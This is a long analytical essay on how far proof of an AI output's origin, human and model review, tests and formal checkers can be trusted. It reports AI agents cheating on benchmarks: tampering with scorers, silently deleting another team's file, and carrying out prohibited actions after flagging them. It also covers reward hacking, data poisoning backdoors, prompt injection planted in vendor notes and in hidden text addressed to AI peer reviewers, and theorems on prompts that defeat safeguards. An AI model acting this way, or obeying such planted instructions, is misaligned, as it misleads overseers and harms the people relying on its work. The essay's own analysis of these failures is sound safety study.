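Suppose the approved model, given ordinary requests, writes a defective file once in 1,000 runs. Suppose also that 1 submitter in 100 looks for defective outputs and submits only those, while the other 99 submit whatever they get. If 100,000 people submit one file each, the 99,000 ordinary submitters send in 99 defective files and the 1,000 selective ones send in 1,000. All 100,000 files come with valid proofs, but 1,099 of them are defective. That is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate the company expected from its tests.

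In symbols, if d is the ordinary defect rate and s is the share of submissions that someone has selected for their defects, the rate among certified outputs is

s + (1 − s)d

When d is small, the overall defect rate depends mostly on s. In the example, 91% of the defective files come from the selective submitters. A better model hardly helps, since cutting the ordinary defect rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, lowers the overall rate only from 1.10% to 1.01%.

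The calculation counts submissions, and attackers may well submit more often than ordinary users. If each selective submitter sends ten files and everyone else still sends one, the defective share rises to 9.3%.

Finding a defective output takes little effort. At a defect rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who reruns an ordinary request needs about 1,000 runs on average to get one. By Solberg's figures for Sable, that many runs of a 4,096-token text would cost a few dollars, and the contributor has to pay for a proof of only the output they submit. An attacker who wants a particular back door would work on the prompt instead, because most accidental defects would be useless to them. But any defect will do for some people, such as a rival who wants the software to fail, or someone paid for each bug they later report.

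Selection can also lower the defect rate. If the ordinary submitters test their files and throw away half of the defective ones, their defect rate falls to about 1 in 2,000. Whether selection helps or hurts depends on what the person selecting wants, which the proof doesn't show. For example, a vitamin company might publish a certified answer in which a respected model calls its product safe. A newspaper reader can't tell from the proof whether the company asked once, or asked 400 times in different words and kept the most favorable reply.

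### How much do ordinary rates differ between models?

The defence based on testing is strongest when models differ a lot, because knowing which model wrote something then changes what to expect from it. Models do differ a lot. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

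The middle column below gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Four of the figures come from Gray Swan's page and the others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. The right-hand column gives the result of the formula above, assuming that people picked out 1% of the submitted work because it contains a cheat.

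| Model | Cheating rate on ordinary tasks | Rate if 1% of submissions are selected cheats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A company that receives work from an unknown agent would therefore learn a lot from proof that the agent was GPT-6.2 Astra rather than Gemini 3.8 Flash, even with a small amount of selection. Selection matters more for the best models. With Astra, the selected 1% accounts for more than half of all the cheating in the right-hand column. As models improve on ordinary requests, dishonest submitters account for a growing share of the cheating that remains.

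However, these rates depend on the conditions a model runs under, and changing the prompt can change them substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Each task required the model to find a hidden string of text, and models cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Warnings in the prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the sternest prompt, and a warning increased cheating in four models.

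Passing a test is weak evidence of quality if the model can cheat on it. Under the ordinary instructions in Kouremetis's study, the average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A verifiable evaluation like the one South and colleagues propose would certify the 41.5% pass rate, because the answers did match.

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in its cybersecurity tests, though it had not prompted any of them to cheat. According to The Decoder, a news site, every leading model the institute tested tried to cheat. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out anyway. AISI used another model to review the runs and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

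### Flaws that come from training

The model itself can also be the problem, even when the person using it is not. The commitment in a proof of origin is a fingerprint of the weights as they are, including any flaws.

Suppose someone slips a few hundred examples of login routines for one software library into a model's training data, all with the same subtle security flaw. The model learns the pattern, and the developer publishes the model's fingerprint without noticing. An honest contributor who then asks the model for a login routine using that library gets one with the flaw, along with a valid proof. This happens even when the company writes the prompt and sets the nonce.

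Testing may not catch this kind of tampering with training data, which is called data poisoning. If the library comes up in one ordinary request in a million, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests has only about a 1% chance of including it. EZKL's documentation lists data poisoning among the dangers its users should worry about.

Training can produce flaws that nobody planted. Developers commonly train models by rewarding them for good results, and a model may learn to cheat if it finds a way to get the reward without doing the work. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misbehaviour. Proving that such a model wrote a file shows that the file came from a model with those habits.

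Proofs of training, which Peng and colleagues include in their survey, can show that a stated procedure, run on stated data, produced a model's weights. Someone still has to judge whether the data were clean, just as someone has to judge whether a prompt was harmless.

Proof of origin does help once someone discovers a flaw in a model's weights. A company that has kept its proofs can list every file those weights produced and check them first, much as a car maker uses serial numbers to recall one batch of brakes.

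### Signed software that was malicious

Signed software has the same problem. In 2020, SolarWinds, which makes network management software, distributed an update that carried its valid signature but contained a hidden back door. Intruders had broken into the system that built the software and added their code before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

Since then many projects have added build records, which are signed statements of which system built a package, from which source code and by which procedure. A build record does for software roughly what proof of origin does for a model's output. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious packages with valid build records under the name of TanStack, a widely used collection of tools for web developers. According to Rapid7, a security company, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared between about 19:20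 and 19:26 UTC, and they contained software for stealing passwords and other credentials.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, describes the attack. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the project. A badly configured automatic check ran the proposed code with the trusted project's privileges. The code altered files in a cache that different build jobs share. When TanStack's real release job next ran, it loaded the altered files, and the attackers' code read the job's temporary identity pass from the machine's memory. With the pass, they could publish packages signed as TanStack.

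The resulting records accurately named the project, the build system and the procedure, so a customer who checked all three would have found nothing wrong. The release jobs had failed because one of TanStack's tests detected a problem, but by then the packages were already public. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes. The usual tools for checking build records don't check whether the job failed. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was hit the same day. Investigators it hired found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

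According to SLSA, a better build system would have stopped this attack. The packages' records met the second level of SLSA's standard, at which a hosted service performs the build and signs the record. That is enough to stop an impostor who publishes a package from somewhere else under a familiar name. TanStack's build system did not meet the third level, which also requires that builds cannot interfere with one another or reach the signing keys.

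The corresponding improvement for AI outputs would be a stronger proof system, but even one with no weaknesses would let a contributor change the output through the prompt. Even at SLSA's third level, people may influence a build through its declared settings, and the customer has to decide whether those settings were acceptable. For a model, the declared setting is the prompt. TanStack's attackers had to break into a build to change its output, whereas the company's contributor only has to write a prompt.

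SLSA also recommends that independent groups rebuild a package from the same source code and compare the results, since a package poisoned during the build will not match. This defence also fails for model outputs. If a model produced a malicious file, running it again with the same prompt and seed gives the same file, which confirms only that the proof of origin was correct.

### Models that attackers can study at home

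Making a model easy to verify can also make it easier to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described this problem in January 2024 in *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. He was discussing systems where the consequences of a model's verdict are hard to reverse, such as an AI judge that settles disputes over money. Keeping the model secret prevents the people who depend on it from checking how it works, but making it public lets an attacker download it, test tricks on their own computer until one succeeds, and then use that trick on the live system.

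The company's rule has this weakness if the approved model is open. The contributor can search for a prompt at home, where the model's provider can't see the failed attempts or close an account. The contributor's copy also lacks the filters that a commercial service puts around a model. A fingerprint of the weights does not cover those filters, so if the company tested the model through a service that blocked dangerous requests, it knows less than it thinks about how the same weights behave on a contributor's machine.

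The features that make a computation checkable also make an attack reliable. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen gives the same answer on every machine, so at temperature zero a prompt that produces a harmful file in private will produce it again when the contributor makes the proof. With random sampling and a nonce from the company, the contributor can't test the exact run in advance, but can still look for a prompt that works with nearly every seed, and a repeat prompt already comes close to that.

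Hiding the weights, as FlashProve does, forces attackers to send their attempts to a service that can watch and limit them. Buterin noted that attackers can still learn about a hidden model from its answers. Hiding the weights also prevents outside researchers from examining them to find harmful prompts before an attacker does.

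## How well can people, other models and automatic checks judge the output itself?

The company could have a person or another model judge a file's contents, or it could run an automatic check such as a set of tests. Each of these methods will sometimes accept a bad file.

### Review as a test with a miss rate

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of defective files that the reviewer accepts. If a share d of incoming files is defective and the reviewer misses a share m of those, the share of all incoming files that are defective and still get through is

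d × m

If 2% of files are defective (d) and review misses 30% of those (m), then 0.6% of all files, or 6 in every 1,000, are defective and still pass review. This share is d times m, so halving either one halves it. The company can lower d by taking work only from a better model, which proof of origin helps it do, and can lower m by reviewing better.

A reviewer who rejects everything misses nothing, so the false alarm rate a, the share of good files that the reviewer rejects, matters too. Among the files that the reviewer accepts, the defective share is

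dm / (dm + (1 − d)(1 − a))

False alarms are a particular problem when defects are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are defective, and the reviewer catches 55 of them but also rejects 6% of the 9,900 good ones. Then 594 of the 649 rejections are mistakes. Whoever handles the rejections will soon notice that about nine in ten are wrong, and may stop reading them carefully.

Miss rates are hard to measure because a company's records include the defects its reviewers caught but not the ones they missed. To measure them, researchers need files with known defects, which they have either planted themselves or found with a stronger check.

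### People as reviewers

Reviewers can't catch a defect in a file they don't read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) that AI agents wrote for popular open-source software. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by agents, and 16% had a person take part in the review. People probably reviewed more than that, because maintainers, the people who look after a project, may read a change without leaving a comment. But if the recorded reviews were the only ones, and reviewers, human or agent, missed 30% of the defects in the pull requests they reviewed, 73% of all defects would have got through.

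Human review also seems to be declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) follows AI-related projects at 224 organisations from early 2024, when its detection methods found no AI-written changes. By the end of the period, 17% of changes showed traces of AI use, while people reviewed a smaller share of changes and left fewer comments per thousand lines. Review declined for both AI-assisted changes and the rest, so greater trust in AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers may be short of time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

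These figures show how often people look, but not how well. Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions come closer to measuring a miss rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

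The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, tool and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
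| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the fuller screens, people missed far fewer violations but took about twice as long. The study is too small to show whether the last two rows differ. After statistical adjustment, the rearranged screen could have reduced unsafe approvals by as much as 20 percentage points or increased them by 4. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30. Half the requests the volunteers saw contained a violation. Someone who sees one in a thousand would presumably be less alert.

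In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved these seven actions 40% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate was still 32%, and 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages.

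For another group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions and sent only the doubtful ones to the user. It sent all seven that went too far, so its miss rate was zero. The users saw the same neutral descriptions as the first group and approved 46% of them. A good detector gives little protection if the person making the final decision doesn't know what it detected or doesn't care.

In everyday use, many people stop reviewing an agent's actions one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often users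 miss a harmful action, but they suggest that asking people for approval more often can make them check less.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues cite a study in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also gave them false confidence. They also cite earlier experiments in which explanations of AI advice could make people rely on it too much, unless the explanations made the advice easier to check.

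### Models as reviewers

A model can read every file and may look where people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some praised the AI reviewers for opening the code behind a paper. One wrote that no human reviewer would have done so, and that the problem the AI found there, if real, made the paper's core data wrong.

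Shen and colleagues measured how often such a reviewer misses a defect, using 90 patches (small changes to existing code) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the original tests, but stronger tests and a later check of every label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three models then reviewed each patch at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's code, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access.

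| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
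| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The researchers count 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests as wrong. At that rate, 1,000 passing patches would include 167 wrong ones, and Opus at high effort would accept 76 of those along with 786 of the 833 correct ones. About 8.8% of the accepted patches would be wrong, roughly half the 16.7% without a reviewer. The review is good value at 12 cents, but Opus's approval doesn't justify accepting a patch unread.

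The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check for something that the original bug report did not require, so a reviewer who accepted the patch may have been right. The bug report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases. All 55 patches were also hard cases by design, since each had already passed a set of tests.

Style affects model judges too. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting scientific papers, without changing the science, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The choice of judge can matter even more than the style. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues got a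 success rate of 96.0% or 2.7% for the same attack, depending on the automatic judge.

### Why a second reviewer often adds little

If one reviewer misses 20% of defects, a company might add a second who also misses 20%, and accept a file only if both approve. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss 20% of what the first missed, and only 4% of defects will get past both. But a defect that is hard for one reviewer to see is often hard for the other. The correlation ρ between their misses measures this. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same files. By the definition of correlation, the share of defects that both miss is

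m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between the misses | Defects that get past both, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.21 | 74 |
| 0.56 | 130 |
| 1 | 200 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked models to pick the better of two answers. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two independent judges were each wrong on 8% of cases, both would be wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on 4.9%, so adding the second judge would remove only about 38% of the first one's errors.

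Adding still more judges soon stops helping. A panel of n judges carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the ten small models this gives 3.5, and for the three leading models 1.4. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth fewer than two independent ones. This measures information rather than the accuracy of a vote, but votes can disappoint as well. On 300 comparisons about safety, the three leading models averaged 71% accuracy individually and 68% by majority vote.

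Choosing judges from different developers may do little to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap in errors among models from the same developer. The newer study of judges found almost no such difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but in both, the more accurate models shared more errors. Using a different kind of program may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised, cheaper judge.

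Asking the same model again helps least. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and no verdict changed. A bug had kept three patches out of their main sample, two of which were wrong by the corrected labels. When the researchers later gave these to all three models at all three effort settings, every review accepted them.

Adding a weaker reviewer that misses different defects can work better than adding a strong one that misses the same defects. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and the small open ones. Suppose the company pairs a reviewer that misses 20% of defects with one that misses 40%, at that correlation. By the same reasoning as before, about 94 defects in 1,000 get past both, compared with 130 for two strong reviewers whose correlation is 0.56. The drawback is that the weaker reviewer will probably reject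 more good files.

People lose this benefit when they use one model to check another. At least one scientist assessing the AI-written reviews confirmed a Claude model's finding by asking Claude Code, a coding agent.

### Authors who know the reviewer

Most of the miss rates above come from outputs that nobody had designed to fool the reviewer. An author who knows what a reviewer rewards can write to satisfy it. For example, if the company reviews files with a publicly available model, the contributor can run the same model first and submit only the files it accepts, which brings the miss rate for that contributor's files close to 100%.

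In the earlier example of 100,000 certified files, 99 had accidental defects and another 1,000 were defective files that someone had deliberately chosen. A reviewer who missed 20% of both kinds would let through about 220 defective files. If the reviewer missed 20% of the accidental kind but 90% of the chosen kind, about 920 would get through. A trial using only accidental defects would show a 20% miss rate in both cases, so the company would have no warning that the reviewer was missing most of the chosen files.

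Shen and colleagues cite a test in which a model judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy at spotting deliberately insecure patches. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes programs that repeatedly revise a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments while leaving the evidence unchanged. It also describes papers with no real experiments behind them that AI reviewers assessed favourably.

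In the best-known public case, a cruder one, researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in papers they had posted online. The newspaper Nikkei Asia reported this in July 2025. The instructions were in white or tiny type that a person would overlook but a model would read with the rest of the text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 instances. Most were instructions to be favourable or recommend acceptance, and three included an outline of strengths to praise.

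An author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. An author at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. That defence is weak, because a harmless instruction would catch those reviewers just as well as a request for praise. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared that hiding such text to win a favourable review is scientific misconduct.

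Some models now resist hidden instructions much better than others, and a company can remove invisible text before a model reads a file. But filtering out persuasive explanations would also remove those from honest contributors.

### A proof that mathematicians accepted without trusting its author

A check can avoid these problems if it depends only on whether each step is valid. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones.

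*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge's reputation as a number theorist probably helped get so many people to check his claim so quickly. But he published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, with no paper for them to judge.

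*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from an axiom or from earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. Persuasive writing and the author's name have no effect on the result. If the kernel works correctly, it accepts no invalid proofs, even if an author tries millions of times to get one through.

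The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis, as experts in Lean and number theory had confirmed.
2. The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people had checked for themselves.
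3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code consists of 175,187 files and that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets an author assume something without proving it, so an extra axiom could hide the whole difficulty. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had changed a definition in it. Sutherland used Claude Code to run these checks, as did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The results did not depend on Claude's opinion, which addresses the concern that it might share errors with the Claude model that produced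 the proof. Rubinstein published his scripts, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them.

Mathematicians accepted the proof before they understood it. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft that explains the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Human reviewers could not have accepted the theorem based on that draft.

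### What a proof checker has to get right

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so an author could prove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

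The false proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different language. Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. A second checker helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes, as is also true of human and model reviewers.

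Experts disagreed about the value of independent checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. De Moura replied in effect that a forger now needs two different bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Both can be right, because AI has made bugs much easier to find, so a defence that was seldom needed before 2026 may be needed now.

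*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a newer checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner made a version called con-ron, which is written in another language and relies on different software. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A false proof would now have to get past several checkers with different weaknesses.

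The checks still require some trust. The proof about con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does, and the computers have to work properly. The people running the checks also have to protect themselves, because a Lean file can contain ordinary program code that runs when someone compiles it. The final checks on the Riemann proof therefore used an exported copy that contained only logical steps. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but the company's contributor might well ask an agent to do so.

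### The property someone states and the property they want

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to judge whether it is the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easy it is to get this wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

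This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because people may take a valid proof of it for a proof of the harder statement they intended.

Experts can check a short statement by reading it, but some are long. According to the same post, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily assume that it stated the main theorem.

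*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement establishes it whatever argument it uses. But the written argument remains unchecked, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse its steps.

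Most of these difficulties did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis. It takes one line to state once the zeta function is defined, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement more than a year before the proof. That statement was safer to rely on because the prover did not write it, just as the company is safer when it writes the prompt itself.

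Few people have stated what they want from software exactly enough for a proof to check it. Suppose a company asks for a sorting routine and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a program could sort the list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger.

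For narrow properties, a proof can still cover every case, which no reviewer can do. If the company proves that a login routine admits only people who enter the right password, it has ruled out every secret phrase that would also let someone in, including ones nobody would think to test. It could also prove that a program sends data only to addresses on a stated list, but someone would still have to check that the contributor's address isn't on the list.

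### Tests as a rough specification

Most software has no formal specification, so developers use tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests have a miss rate because they can leave out a case that matters, and a false alarm rate because they can require something that nobody needs.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of AI coding ability, suffered from both. *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects. A model's fix counts if it passes the benchmark's tests. People had screened the tasks for fairness, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

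OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* documents false alarms, in which tests reject working solutions. The company audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had this fault. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. A model that scored 80% may therefore have solved more than 80% of the tasks. Models had also been trained on some of the solutions, which raises scores.

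The tests also often passed faulty patches. Shen and colleagues found that 2,682 of 14,446 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, or 18.6%, failed a stronger set. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to judge AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. A maintainer may reject working code because it is clumsy or ignores the project's conventions, so some of these patches did what the report asked, but the tests checked only part of what the maintainers wanted.

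*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines tests that the model can't see with a checklist written by maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

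This standard is closer to what the company wants from its contributors, but it is still a list that someone wrote in advance. The login routine with a secret phrase could satisfy both the hidden tests and the checklist. To catch it, a maintainer would have to notice the extra condition in the code, which the contributor would have disguised.

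## Must there always be a prompt that defeats the safeguards?

Reviewers and tests miss some bad files, so the company would be much safer if its approved model could never write one. Safeguards can't prevent every case, because a model will copy a pasted routine whose harm depends on information the model doesn't have. They are more likely to stop harm they can detect, such as a program that plainly steals passwords. Since 2023, several researchers have published proofs that bear on whether there will always be a prompt that gets past such safeguards.

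A defender wants to know whether a working prompt exists, whether an attacker can find it with the resources they have, and whether blocking it would also block useful requests. A proof that a working prompt exists answers only the first question, but people easily mistake it for an answer to all three.

### A model as a mixture of two writers

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves the best-known theorem on this question. Roughly, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, a long enough prompt can make that behaviour likely.

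"Any chance at all" seems an easy condition to meet. The usual sampling rule gives every token a probability above zero unless the temperature is zero, so every text has some chance of appearing. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that refusal training often leaves this unchanged. If training only multiplies each output's probability by some positive factor, it can make a harmful output extremely rare but not impossible.

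The theorem needs more than this. Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer and a well-behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good writers give to it, and α is the bad writer's share before anyone types a prompt. The prompt then acts as evidence about which writer is at work. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad writer are

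α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose the bad writer starts with a share of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely to come from the bad writer than from the good one. After three sentences the odds are even, and after five they are 10,000 to 1 in the bad writer's favour, so the model continues the text almost exactly as the bad writer would.

Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a working prompt with a length, in sentences, of about

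(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad writer's, and β measures how easy it is to tell the writers apart. On average, each sentence from the bad writer raises the natural logarithm of the odds by more than β. Multiplying the odds by 100 per sentence corresponds to a β of about 4.6.

Reducing α gives the defender little protection, because the prompt length that the theorem requires grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. If more refusal training cut α from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker in the example would need only one or two more sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and releasing only the best-behaved one has the same small effect. Developer instructions placed ahead of the user's prompt can help more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the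 model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker's text has to outweigh them too.

To test whether real models behave like this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable views, then used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original's replies turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to the length the fitted formula predicted. For the Llama models and behaviours they studied, they estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of two to eight sentences.

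### How much of the conclusion is in the assumption

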